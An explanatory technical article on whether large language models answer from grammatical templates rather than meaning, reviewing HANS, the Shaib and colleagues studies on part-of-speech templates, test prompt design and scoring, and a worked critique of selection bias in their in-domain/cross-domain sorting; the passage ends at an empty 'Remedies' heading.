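# Syntactic shortcuts in large language models: testing whether a model answers from grammar or from meaning

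## What a syntactic shortcut is

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from very large amounts of example text, and some of what it learns has little to do with meaning. If most questions about countries in that text share one grammatical pattern, the model can use the pattern alone as a clue that the answer is a country. A model takes a syntactic shortcut when it relies on such a pattern instead of the question's meaning.

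In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) first give an example in which a trained model correctly answers "France" to the question "Where is Paris located?" The model also answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which is meaningless but has the same order of word classes (adverb, verb, proper noun, verb). They do not name the model, and in their caption to the example they claim only that such an answer may come from over-reliance on syntax. Adam Zewe, who covered the study for MIT News, likewise writes that a model "might" answer this way. The example illustrates the hypothesis but cannot establish it alone, partly because both questions contain the word "Paris", and a model that had simply stored the pair Paris and France would give the same two answers.

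### The basic terms

A part-of-speech tag is a label for the grammatical class of a word, such as noun, verb or adverb. Some tag sets make finer distinctions than others. Shaib and colleagues use the 57-tag set from spaCy, a software library for processing text. It has different tags for "went" (past tense) and "gone" (past participle), and it separates "where", "when" and "how" from ordinary adverbs such as "very". The two questions in the Paris example therefore match only under a coarser set, which labels both "where" and "quickly" as adverbs.

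A syntactic template is a sequence of part-of-speech tags that occurs often in a body of text. For example, "Can you guide me on how to" has the sequence modal verb, personal pronoun, verb, personal pronoun, preposition, question adverb, "to". Shaib and colleagues counted that sequence 87 times in one collection of prompts used for safety training. Any words of the right classes fit the template, so "Should we tell them about where to" matches it too.

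A domain is the subject area or task that a prompt belongs to. "Where is Paris located?" belongs to geography and "What food do they eat in Paris?" to cuisine. The term is narrower in some parts of the study than in others. In the controlled experiment, a domain is one type of fact, such as the country a place lies in or a person's occupation. In the tests of released models, it is a whole dataset with its own task, such as labelling short messages as positive or negative. Shaib gave Zewe the example of news, where a model learns a way of constructing sentences along with the content.

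Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of openly available models already trained on 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), on 21,606 short examples. Post-training is a wider term for all the training that turns a base model into an assistant, including fine-tuning on instructions and reinforcement learning, in which the model's outputs receive rewards. A base model given "Where is Paris located?" may well continue with a second question, as on a quiz sheet, whereas a post-trained model answers.

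Post-training can also tie grammar to topic by accident. FlanV2, a widely used collection of instructions, pairs existing questions and answers with a separate, fixed set of prompt wordings for each task. Someone who saw only the grammar of a prompt could often guess the task, though a model doesn't have to use this clue.

### When a correlation is spurious

A spurious correlation is one that holds in the training data but not in the task the model is meant to perform. Shaib and colleagues give a computable version of this. They call a template t spuriously predictive in a domain d when its frequency within the domain, P(t | d), is significantly larger than its frequency in the whole dataset, P(t). A hypothetical template that accounted for 40% of the geography prompts and 2% of all prompts would meet this definition.

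This definition relies on frequencies alone, and there is a good argument that frequencies can't settle what counts as a shortcut. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) considers the sentence "the pizza was amazing" in a set of restaurant reviews where both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive ratings. He argues that the two correlations differ, contrary to Matt Gardner and colleagues, who had argued in 2021 that every simple correlation between a word and a label is spurious because context can always overturn a single word's contribution. It is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but hard to imagine reviewers who use "amazing" as a complaint. Also, changing "pizza" to "movie" usually leaves the verdict unchanged, whereas changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it.

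He then builds a small grammar that generates positive pizza reviews and negative sushi reviews with probability (1 + α)/4 each, and negative pizza reviews and positive sushi reviews with probability (1 − α)/4 each. α sets how strongly the food and the verdict are correlated. When α is 0.6, four out of five pizza reviews are positive, so the word "pizza" predicts the verdict quite well. But swapping the food in a review would not change its verdict. In another town α might be negative, and a model that had relied on "pizza" would often predict the wrong verdict.

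A feature can also matter to the answer without correlating with it. If the grammar uses "was" and "wasn't" equally often, whatever the verdict, then neither the verb nor the adjective alone predicts the verdict, yet changing either one reverses it. Correlation therefore doesn't show whether a feature is relevant to the answer. Deciding that requires knowledge of the task, here the knowledge that the verdict in a review does not depend on the name of the dish. Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness cannot be meaningfully defined without such knowledge.

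The same holds for templates. News reports favour certain sentence patterns, and a model that writes news in those patterns makes no mistake. The link between pattern and domain is spurious only for a task in which the pattern should not decide the answer. It should not decide the answer to a question about Paris, because "How is Paris pronounced?" has exactly the same fine-grained tags as "Where is Paris located?", and its answer is not "France". Anyone who knows English can see this, but a table of tag frequencies does not show it. A high count for a template in one domain therefore suggests where to test, but a test is still needed to show whether the model relies on the template.

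### Earlier work on shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, defined shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. One of their examples is an image classifier that recognises cows on grass but misses them on a beach. They also trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures of the same kind, but did no better than chance once the positions stopped following that rule. It had learned to use location, not shape. No test drawn from the same source as the training pictures could have revealed this, because location and shape always gave the same answer in those pictures. Language models took similar shortcuts. BERT, a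 widely used model of the period, beat chance at picking the right line of argument by detecting the word "not". Geirhos and colleagues adapted a rule of caution from animal psychology, that one should never attribute a result to a high-level ability if shortcut learning can adequately explain it.

The classic test for grammar is HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built for natural language inference in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. In this task, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, meaning that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. The usual training set, MNLI, has about 393,000 sentence pairs from paid online workers. McCoy and colleagues suspected that models trained on it rely on three rules of thumb. A model using the lexical overlap rule predicts entailment whenever all the words in the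 hypothesis appear in the premise. With the subsequence rule, it does so when the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, and with the constituent rule, when the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. All three rules often give the right label, and MNLI contains few counterexamples.

To catch a model using these rules, they wrote thirty sentence templates, five for each rule where it gives the right label and five where it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 pairs from each. (A template here is a sentence frame with slots for particular words, a narrower thing than a sequence of tags.) They chose the vocabulary so that every sentence was plausible, which kept a model from succeeding by spotting absurd hypotheses. BERT, then the state of the art, scored 84% on MNLI itself. On HANS, where guessing gives 50%, it did as follows:

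| Rule of thumb | A pair on which the rule fails | MNLI pairs for / against the rule | BERT where the rule is right | BERT where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | "The doctors visited the lawyer" / "The lawyer visited the doctors" | 2,158 / 261 | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | "The judges heard the actors resigned" / "The judges heard the actors" | 1,274 / 72 | 99% | 4% |
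| Constituent | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" / "The actor slept" | 1,004 / 58 | 98% | 16% |

Three other models with quite different designs scored between 1% and 11% where the rules fail. Unlike the models, online workers did about equally well whether or not the rule gave the right label. They got 76% of the pairs right, and three people with training in linguistics averaged 97%. BERT seems to have had the grammatical knowledge it needed. Earlier work had shown that it was good at matching verbs to their subjects, yet it got none of the pairs right in which the subject and object swap places. For this reason, McCoy and colleagues attribute the failure mostly to the training data, and a further experiment supports them. When they added 30,000 pairs of the HANS type to the training set, BERT scored 100% on every part of HANS. When they left some sentence types out of the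 added data, the results on those types were mixed, and on several of them BERT did much worse than before. Its accuracy fell most on passives. BERT had always accepted the inference from "The authors were supported by the tourists" to "The tourists supported the authors". After training that included only the misleading passives, it rejected every such pair, probably because it had learned a new rule that a passive premise entails nothing.

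Researchers still use HANS. In *UNMASK* (2026), a BERT model with ordinary training scored 52% on HANS overall and about 10% (plus or minus almost ten points) on the overlap pairs where the rule fails. Larger models do better. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MNLI with no worked examples in the prompt. The 82% may be inflated, because HANS has been public since 2019 and may have been in GPT-4o's training data. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) found that large language models still use shortcuts, mainly on inference tasks, and that a few worked examples in the prompt were not enough to stop this.

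### What the link to topic adds

The rules behind HANS concern the overlap between two sentences, in models trained for a single task. With only one task, grammar cannot point to a topic. An assistant, however, has been trained to follow instructions on many tasks, and the grammar of a prompt can indicate which one is being asked for. Shaib and colleagues add this link between template and domain, and look for it in models that have gone through several rounds of training and alignment, including GPT-4o.

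The link would do harm in two ways. A model could confidently answer a meaningless string of words, as in the clouded Paris example. It could also misread a valid question whose grammar is typical of another topic, such as answering "France" to a question about French food that is phrased like a geography question. The second failure is more worrying in practice, because few users type nonsense but many phrase things in unexpected ways.

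Shaib and colleagues acknowledge that syntax can hardly be separated completely from meaning in practice, which limits every test of this kind. They restrict themselves to sequences of part-of-speech tags because one sequence can plausibly carry many meanings. That is reasonable, but the tags still carry some meaning. For example, the tag for question adverbs covers only a handful of words, and a reader who sees it knows that someone is asking about a place, a time, a manner or a reason. A model that responds to this tag is therefore responding in part to what the question means.

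Geirhos and colleagues require a good test to have a well-defined intended solution, but the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" has no right answer, unless one counts a remark that it makes no sense. A reply of "France" might come from a shortcut, a stored fact, or a guess at what the user meant to ask. A single odd reply is therefore not enough to show a shortcut, and Shaib and colleagues compare replies over five wordings of each prompt, with templates from the prompt's own domain and from others. The tester checks whether the model's answer changes when the meaning changes but the grammar doesn't, and whether it stays the same when the grammar changes but the meaning doesn't.

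## Finding grammatical templates in training data

The search for a shortcut begins with the tag sequences that recur in the training data. Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) developed the method for finding them in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, and the later study of shortcuts relies on it. They applied it mostly to text written by language models, because they wanted to know why that text sounds repetitive even when the words are new, but it works the same way on prompts.

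### Extracting the templates

A program called a tagger first labels every word and punctuation mark with a grammatical tag. A second program slides a window of four to eight tags along the text and counts each sequence. Any sequence whose count reaches a set threshold is a template. Shaib and colleagues released the procedure as a software package called *diversity*, which also lists the text that matches each template.

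The following sentence comes from the controlled experiment in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, with Paris and France filled in:

| Word | Tag | Grammatical class |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | NNP | proper noun, singular |
| is | VBZ | verb, third person singular present |
| generally | RB | adverb |
| understood | VBN | verb, past participle |
| to | TO | "to" before a verb |
| have | VB | verb, base form |
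| a | DT | determiner |
| fundamental | JJ | adjective |
| association | NN | noun, singular |
| with | IN | preposition |
| France | NNP | proper noun, singular |
| . | . | punctuation |

A six-tag window fits into this sentence in seven places. One covers "is generally understood to have a", which is tagged VBZ RB VBN TO VB DT. If another sentence in the data contains "is widely expected to win the", which has the same tags, the count for that sequence goes up by one. Across all five window lengths, the first sentence contributes 35 sequences, most of which will probably never reach the threshold.

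### Choosing a tagger, a length and a threshold

As the Paris example showed, more sentences count as alike under a coarser tag set, so template counts rise and each template covers a wider variety of sentences. A finer set may split one habit of phrasing into several templates, all too rare to meet the threshold. Shaib and colleagues used spaCy's tagger with the 36 word tags of the Penn Treebank, a standard annotated collection of English. They studied only English, and they note that taggers make mistakes, particularly on other languages.

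A template can change depending on how the tagger handles hyphens. One template in the 2025 study comes from the prompt opening "Come up with a question and stream-of-consciousness explanation". Shaib and colleagues give this opening ten tags, counting "stream-of-consciousness" as three words and skipping the hyphens. A tagger that kept the hyphenated term as one word would give eight. A tester should therefore use the same tagger, with the same settings, for the training data and the test prompts.

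Short windows mostly match ordinary English patterns, such as determiner, adjective, noun, preposition ("the old man in"), which turns up in almost any text. Longer sequences are rarer and more distinctive. One seven-tag template from the 2024 study matches both "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class", which share only the word "a". In summaries of medical evidence, most models used templates more often than human writers only when the templates were six or more tags long. Very long sequences often recur because somebody has copied the same words, so researchers should read the matched text to rule this out.

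The frequency threshold for templates has to grow with the amount of text. For 500 film summaries, Shaib and colleagues kept the 100 most common sequences, the rarest of which occurred four times. Four occurrences in several million prompts would mean very little. But a high threshold for the whole dataset can discard a template that is rare overall and very common in one small domain, which is the kind a shortcut depends on. Applying the threshold within each domain is safer.

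### How often models repeat templates

Shaib and colleagues had nine models, including GPT-4o, summarise film reviews. On average, 95% of the summaries contained at least one template of length six, compared with 38% of human texts. The human figure is the average of 46% for human-written summaries and 29% for the reviews being summarised.

Length explains part of the gap. The human summaries of films averaged 25 words and the models' summaries between 93 and 204, and a longer text has more chances to contain a template. The rate per 100 words allows for this:

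| Texts summarised | Human summaries with a template | Model summaries with a template | Templates per 100 words, human | Templates per 100 words, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 46% | 89–100% | 4.0 | 4.1–15.1 |
| News articles | 36% | 83–97% | 1.3 | 2.4–4.2 |
| Medical evidence | 83% | 67–100% | 4.9 | 1.1–5.2 |

For news, every model still repeats templates far more than the human summarisers do. For films, OLMo-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-4o are barely above the human rate, while the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models are at least three times above it. For medical evidence, seven of the nine models are below the human rate, because people who write such reviews also follow a set form. Whether models use templates more than people do therefore depends on the kind of text and the model, and the contrast between 95% and 38% makes the finding look stronger than it is.

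Making OLMo-7B choose words more randomly had little effect on how often its film summaries contained a template. Across ten settings, the share stayed between 96% and 98%.

### Where the templates come from

OLMo's pretraining data, Dolma, is public, so Shaib and colleagues could look there for the source of the model's templates. They tagged a random sample of 10 billion tokens and listed the 50,000 most common sequences of six tags. About 75% of the templates in OLMo's output were on this list, compared with 34% of randomly chosen sequences that were not templates. (Their abstract gives 76% and 35%, and describes the second figure as the one for human-written text.) The templates also ranked higher on the list, with a median position of about 338, compared with 9,651 for the non-template sequences.

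The other 25% may well occur in Dolma too, since a sequence could miss the list by being less common. The comparison with random sequences somewhat favours the templates, because they were selected for being frequent in English text, and sequences that are frequent in one large body of English tend to be frequent in another. OLMo's saved intermediate versions provide better evidence that it learned the templates in pretraining. The first, saved after 4 billion tokens, already predicted text matching the templates much better than other text. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, was about 200 for the matching text and 500 for the rest.

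In a further experiment, OLMo sometimes kept the grammar of a text while changing its content. When given the opening of a common passage from its training data, it reproduced the original's exact words in 5.3% of cases and its sequence of part-of-speech tags in 6.4%. In one case where only the tags matched, it repeated a sentence about industrial rents in a particular town but gave the wrong rent.

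### Measuring the link between template and domain

None of these counts involves a topic. To find a link, one compares how often a template occurs within a domain with how often it occurs overall, as in the definition of a spuriously predictive template given earlier. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 prompts, 1,000 of them about geography, and a certain template occurs in 450:

| | With the template | Without it | Total |
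|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Other domains | 50 | 8,950 | 9,000 |
| All prompts | 450 | 9,550 | 10,000 |

The template appears in 400 of the 1,000 geography prompts (40%) and 450 of all 10,000 prompts (4.5%), so it is almost nine times as frequent in geography as it is overall. The probability that a prompt with this template is about geography is more useful to a model. That probability is 400/450, or 89%, compared with 10% for prompts overall.

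Both directions are worth reporting, because a template that occurs in four geography prompts and nowhere else predicts geography perfectly, but a model would gain almost nothing in training by learning it. Reporting the frequency outside the domain, here 50/9,000 or about 0.6%, also helps because the overall frequency includes the domain itself. If geography made up half of the dataset, no template could be more than twice as frequent there as overall, however strong the link.

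The definition requires the difference to be significant, but Shaib and colleagues do not name a test or a cut-off. With 400 cases out of 450, the choice of test doesn't matter, but small counts need more care. If a template occurs in five prompts and three are about geography, chance alone would produce a share that high about 0.9% of the time. Many templates were searched, and among 500 like this one, about four would reach that share by chance. Raw counts, such as the 87 occurrences of one template in the safety prompts, can't establish significance without a count for the rest of the training data, which the 2025 study does not give.

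### Why instruction data carries such links

The FlanV2 instruction collection links grammar to task because of how it was built. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) built its first version from 62 existing datasets to teach a model to follow instructions. They wrote ten prompt wordings by hand for each dataset and put each example into one of its dataset's ten wordings, chosen at random. They used up to 30,000 examples per dataset, so a single wording could appear about 3,000 times.

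One of their example instructions is "Is the sentiment of this movie review positive or negative?" Its part-of-speech tags are VBZ DT NN IN DT NN NN JJ CC JJ. "Is the soup at this hotel restaurant hot or cold?" has the same tags but asks for something else. If the training data contains thousands of copies of the first question and nothing like the second, the grammar identifies the task as reliably as the meaning does. Instructions are supposed to indicate the task, and Wei and colleagues found that models trained without them did much worse on new tasks. The problem is that the grammar and the meaning always match in such repetitive data, like location and shape in the pictures of stars and moons.

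The current version, *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023), is larger and more varied. It merges the original with two other big collections and with reasoning, dialogue and programming data, for a total of 1,836 tasks. It adds hundreds of wordings, varies the layout, and sometimes leaves out the list of possible answers. It also reverses some tasks, so that the model receives an answer and has to write the question. Reversal pairs the same subject matter with different grammar, which should weaken a link between the two. It does much less to weaken a link between grammar and task, because the reversed task has its own wordings. The later discussion of repairs covers whether such variety prevents shortcuts.

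Fixed wordings also make the cause of a link harder to identify. If a template always comes with the same words, a model may have learned the words and ignored the grammar, and counting tags cannot show which it learned. FlanV2 is a good place to look for shortcuts, and several released models score worse on its tasks when the wording comes from another task. But to tell whether a model relies on grammar, the tester has to change the words while keeping the tags.

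### Models reproduce the grammar of their sources

A link in the training data between grammar and kind of text can do harm only if models learn it. *Domain Regeneration* (Ju, Blix and Williams, 2025) tested whether they do by having Llama and Mistral models write their own versions of texts from three domains. For Wikipedia and news, the models received the first 256 and 180 words of an article, respectively, and wrote the rest. For answers from "Explain Like I'm 5", an online forum for simple explanations, they received only the question. The researchers then compared the results with the human originals on readability and four measures of sentence structure, such as how deeply phrases are nested.

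The models' texts differed by domain instead of drifting towards one average style, and Ju and colleagues conclude that the models encode differences between domains. But on nearly every measure, the models' sentences varied less than the human ones and contained fewer of the rare, complex structures. Ju and colleagues also suggest that models make complex text more complex and simple text simpler. The evidence for this is weaker, because the 70-billion-parameter Llama's forum answers were simpler than the originals on only two of the five measures.

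Shaib and colleagues cite this study as confirmation that models can learn domain through syntax, but it supports that claim only indirectly. The models were given a topic and produced suitable grammar, whereas a model that takes a shortcut infers a topic from the grammar of a prompt. For Wikipedia and news, the models could also have copied the style of the opening they were shown.

Grammatical templates can also pass from one model to another. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher". In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, each on the output of one of five teachers, and tried to identify each student's teacher. They fitted a simple classifier to recognise the teachers by the 50 most common four-tag sequences in the teachers' texts, then ran it on the students'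 texts. It identified the right teacher in 51% to 71% of cases, depending on the dataset, compared with 20% for guessing. (These figures are from the paper's table; some in its text differ by several points.) A classifier that used short word sequences scored 44% to 68% and did slightly better than the template classifier on one of the seven datasets.

So a student does take on some of its teacher's grammar, although grammar is no longer the best way to identify the teacher. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026), which compares the probabilities that different models assign to a text, picked the right teacher out of ten for all seven real distilled models it examined. Fine-tuning data written by another model may still carry the constructions that model uses most, so anyone looking for shortcuts should tag and count them as they would in prompts written by people.

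## Writing test prompts and scoring the answers

Once a tester has found a template that is much more common in one domain than elsewhere, the next job is to write prompts that keep the template and change the meaning, or the reverse. Shaib and colleagues word each prompt in five ways, and call these settings exact, synonym, antonym, disfluent and paraphrase. These are their wordings for the relation between a place and its country, with Paris as the place:

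| Setting | Prompt | Tags | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with | as in training | as in training |
| Synonym | Paris is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to | same | roughly the same |
| Antonym | Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with | same | supposedly reversed |
| Disfluent | Paris operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under | same | none |
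| Paraphrase | One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between Paris and | different | the same |

All five wordings end with the country, so the tester can leave it out and let the model finish the sentence. The expected ending is always "France", even where the rest of the sentence no longer supports that answer.

The exact prompt uses wording the model saw in training. The synonym prompt uses new words with the same part-of-speech tags and much the same meaning, so a model that has learned more than the exact wording should still complete it. Zewe describes the words in the disfluent prompt as random, but each must belong to the same word class as the word it replaces ("operates" for "is", "purple" for "fundamental").

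A model that answers from meaning should give "France" for the exact, synonym and paraphrase prompts and something else for the antonym and disfluent prompts. A model that answers from the template should give "France" for every prompt except the paraphrase. The antonym, disfluent and paraphrase prompts need the most care in writing because only they distinguish the two kinds of model.

### How a test prompt can fail

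The antonym prompt in the table is a double negative. "Lack" reverses "have" and "detachment" reverses "association", so a city that lacks a detachment from France is attached to it. The word "superficial" adds ambiguity, because lacking a superficial detachment could also mean having a deep one. A careful reader might well answer "France", and the tester would then count a sensible answer as a sign that the model ignores meaning.

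Another of the study's antonym prompts, "Common ignorance suggests that Paris rarely connects to", has the same problem. If only ignorant people think the connection is rare, it is presumably common. Both prompts went wrong because the writer replaced several words with their opposites. Changing one word is safer. For example, "Paris is generally understood to lack a fundamental association with" has the same tags as the exact wording and clearly reverses its meaning.

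Even a clearly worded antonym prompt can have many right answers. Most countries, for example, are right answers to a prompt asking which country Paris lacks a fundamental association with. Shaib and colleagues tested released models on Sentiment140, a set of short messages labelled by mood. One of their antonym prompts was "What is not the attitude of this bulletin?", with the options positive, negative and neutral. For a positive message, both "negative" and "neutral" are right. A model that answers "neutral" may have taken the "not" into account, or it may have ignored it and misclassified the message. Adding "not" also adds a part-of-speech tag, so if the exact-wording prompt was the same question without "not", the antonym prompt no longer has the same template.

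A prompt's wording can also be too vague. "A fundamental association with" does not mention countries, and a person who had never seen the training data might reasonably complete the sentence about Paris with "the Eiffel Tower". A model can learn that the answer should be a country only by training on this wording. The vagueness is most harmful when a pair from one domain goes into a template from another. In one published example, which uses the pair United Kingdom and London, the model completed "United Kingdom is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" with "England". This counted as wrong, although the prompt does not specify a capital city. In another, the model completed "There is a fundamental association linking Catalonia with its corresponding" with "province", where the expected answer was "Spain". "Province" fits the sentence better. Naming the relation in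 the prompt would prevent such cases, but it would add a word like "country" that points to the domain by itself.

Whether a prompt matches its template can also depend on the tagger. In the synonym prompt, "connection to" ends in a preposition, which spaCy tags as IN, like the "with" in the exact wording. Under the original Penn Treebank rules, every "to" has the tag TO, so a tagger that follows them would find a different template. The tester should run every finished prompt through the tagger and check that templates from different domains are not too similar. Shaib and colleagues compared the pairs of adjacent tags in each template and found little overlap between most domains.

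Language models can write such prompts in bulk, but people need to check them. For *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026), a study of how models represent grammar and meaning internally, researchers asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for 250 templates and then for up to 100 sentences on each. They read the output and removed templates that kept producing odd sentences or had fewer than five sentences, which left 2,098 sentences on 96 templates. The same procedure would suit synonym prompts. For disfluent prompts, people need to check that nobody can find a sensible reading. Publishing the prompts also helps, as *FLUKE* (2025), a set of robustness tests based on linguistic changes, did with its validated modifications.

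A tester can also check rewordings by running them on models. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) tested whether context added to questions from a statistics test gave away or obscured the answers. The researchers collected 30 replies to each original question and 30 to each altered one from each of 26 models, then compared the numbers of correct replies. The differences centred on zero for every model. The researchers acknowledge that this does not prove that each alteration is neutral, because some may help and others hurt by the same amount. An average does not help in checking an antonym prompt, because a single double negative can produce a wrong verdict about that prompt. Asking a few people to complete each sentence would catch most of these double negatives.

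### The scoring rule

Shaib and colleagues score a model with a quantity they call risk. In simple notation, for a set of prompts 𝒫, it is

R(𝒫) = Σ P(y | x), summed over every prompt x in 𝒫.

Here x is a prompt that puts one subject in one wording, such as Paris in the synonym wording, and y is the answer that training paired with that subject, such as "France" for Paris. P(y | x) is the probability that the model answers y to prompt x, and Σ adds up these probabilities for all the prompts in the set.

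The name "risk" is misleading because in statistics it normally means expected error, so lower is better. Here it is the sum of the probabilities of the correct answer, so higher values mean better performance. However, the answer counted as correct, y, stays the same in all five settings. A high value for the disfluent prompt therefore means that the model still gives the original answer even though the prompt no longer calls for any answer. The sum also grows with the number of prompts, so the tester has to divide by that number before comparing sets of different sizes.

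There are two sets of reworded prompts. 𝒫⁺ contains the wordings that keep the meaning, and 𝒫⁻ those that break it. For a finding of a syntactic shortcut, Shaib and colleagues require two things:

1. The model performs well on both 𝒫⁺ and 𝒫⁻ when the template belongs to the domain of the question.
2. Its performance drops a lot when the template comes from another domain.

If the model fails 𝒫⁻, its answers depend on something in the words. If it does equally well with any template, the template can't be the source of its answers. Paraphrases keep the meaning, so they belong with 𝒫⁺, but a model that relied entirely on the template would fail them. It is better to report their scores separately than to average them with the synonym scores.

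The tester should define "well" and "a lot" with numbers before seeing any results. The tester should also treat each subject, rather than each prompt, as the unit when calculating the margin of error, because fifty prompts about Paris provide much less information than one prompt about each of fifty cities.

Most of the published scores are the share of prompts that got a correct reply. In the fine-tuning experiment, the models used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, so each prompt gets one fixed reply that is either right or wrong. For the released models, the scoring depended on the task. For Sentiment140 and E-SNLI (a set of inference questions), Shaib and colleagues searched the reply for the name of the correct option. This method can count "neutral, not positive" as an answer of "positive", so it helps to read a sample of replies. For Newsroom, a set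 of news summaries, they measured how many two-word sequences the model's summary shared with a reference summary, and counted it as correct if its score was above a natural break in the distribution. Moving that threshold would change the results, so a tester should report scores for more than one threshold.

### Six score profiles

Performance in the different settings, with templates from the right domain and from others, gives a score profile. Shaib and colleagues distinguish six. In-domain here means that the template belongs to the domain of the question, and cross-domain that it comes from another:

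| Profile | Exact, in-domain | Synonym, in-domain | Antonym and disfluent, in-domain | Cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | high | high | low | same as in-domain |
| Task not learned | low | low | low | low |
| Memorised pairs | high | high | high | high in every setting |
| Memorised prompt | high | low | low | not needed for the diagnosis |
| Word-domain link | high | high | low | low in every setting |
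| Syntax-domain link | high | high | high | much lower |

A model that has memorised pairs links Paris with France and gives that answer whatever else the sentence contains. A model that has memorised a prompt answers correctly only when the wording matches the training sentence. A model that has learned a word-domain link uses particular words to identify the domain. For example, it might name a country because the prompt contains "association" or "connection".

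Paraphrase scores are high for a correct model and for one that has memorised the pairs, and low for one that has memorised the prompt. They should also be low for a model that relies on a syntax-domain link, because the paraphrase does not contain the template. For a model that relies on a word-domain link, they depend on which words the paraphrase keeps. The paraphrase for the country relation keeps "fundamental association", so a model that relied on those two words might pass it.

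Real models rarely match a row exactly. Shaib and colleagues planted a syntax-domain link in base OLMo-2 models, and those models got most of the disfluent prompts wrong even in-domain, so a low disfluent score does not rule out such a link. The antonym score is therefore the main sign that a model ignores meaning, which makes the double negatives a serious weakness.

The table also has two pairs of rows with identical in-domain scores. A correct model scores the same in-domain as one with a word-domain link, and a model with memorised pairs scores the same as one with a syntax-domain link. Only the cross-domain scores separate the models in each pair, so the test depends on sorting the prompts correctly into in-domain and cross-domain.

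### Sorting prompts when the training data is unknown

In the fine-tuning experiment, the researchers chose which template to train with which domain, so they can easily sort prompts into in-domain and cross-domain. A tester may have no record of a released model's training data, so Shaib and colleagues sort by the model's own answers instead. They give the model each entity pair in several exact wordings. The wordings it answers correctly count as in-domain for that pair, and the rest count as cross-domain. In their example, a model gets the first, second and fourth of five wordings right for Paris and France, so those three are in-domain and the other two are cross-domain. They leave out pairs that the model gets right in every wording, since these have no cross-domain prompts. They then test the synonym, antonym, disfluent and paraphrase versions of each wording and compare the two groups.

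The rule puts easy cases in the in-domain group and difficult ones in the cross-domain group, whatever made them easy or difficult. Its rationale is that a model that has linked a template to a domain should do better with that template than with others, so its successes should show which templates it has linked. But a model can also succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to a template's domain. For example, a message may be plainly cheerful or hard to judge, a fact may be well known, or the wording may be clumsy.

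The size of this effect is easy to work out for an invented model that has no link between grammar and domain at all. Take 2,000 combinations of a pair and a wording. The model answers half of them correctly with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3. These probabilities hold for the exact wording and for its synonym version, and the two answers are independent of each other. On average, the results are:

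| | Easy combinations (0.9) | Difficult combinations (0.3) | Total | Correct on the synonym version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right on exact, so "in-domain" | 900 | 300 | 1,200 | 810 + 90 = 900 (75%) |
| Wrong on exact, so "cross-domain" | 100 | 700 | 800 | 90 + 210 = 300 (37.5%) |

Synonym accuracy is 0.75 in-domain and 0.375 cross-domain. The selection alone produces this gap, which makes the model seem to lose half its accuracy when the template comes from the wrong domain, even though no template is related to a domain.

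The general formula is short. If p is the probability of success for a combination and m is its average over all combinations, the expected gap is

Var(p) / (m(1 − m)),

where Var(p) is the variance of p, a measure of how much the combinations differ in difficulty. In the example, m is 0.6 and each p lies 0.3 away from it, so the variance is 0.09 and the gap is 0.09/0.24, or 0.375. The gap disappears only if all combinations are equally difficult. It also equals the correlation between success on the exact wording and success on the synonym version, so any model that tends to get the same cases right in both will show one.

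Models tend to get the same cases right when the prompt changes. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) compared models' robustness to prompt changes with a random baseline. The models exceeded the baseline by an average of 43.4% on IMDB, a set of film reviews, and 62.9% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Some of the changes were as slight as replacing spaces with tabs. Swapping most of the words for synonyms would probably weaken the correlation between correct answers before and after the change, but models would still exceed the baseline unless the correlation disappeared entirely.

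Filtering out the pairs that a model always gets right may reduce the effect. In the example, the filter makes no difference if each combination is easy or difficult independently of the others. If difficulty depends on the pair instead, so that a well-known fact is easy in every wording, the filter removes many of the easy pairs. With five wordings per pair and the same probabilities, in-domain accuracy falls to about 0.61 and cross-domain accuracy stays at 0.375, a gap of about 0.23.

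The effect can also change the diagnosis. Suppose the invented model has memorised its pairs imperfectly and answers from them in every setting, including antonym and disfluent. It then scores 0.75 in-domain and 0.375 cross-domain in each setting, which looks like a syntax-domain link. A model that reads the prompts properly but fails on some difficult cases would show the gap only in settings that preserve the meaning, which would look like a word-domain link. In their discussion of limitations, Shaib and colleagues mention that they don't know what GPT-4o and Llama-4 were trained on and that they did not study reasoning models, but they do not mention selection.

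The released models may still have a shortcut, since a real link between template and domain would also produce a gap under this rule. But the tester cannot tell from the size of the gap whether it reflects such a link or ordinary differences in difficulty, unless they know how large a gap to expect from difficulty alone.

### Remedies

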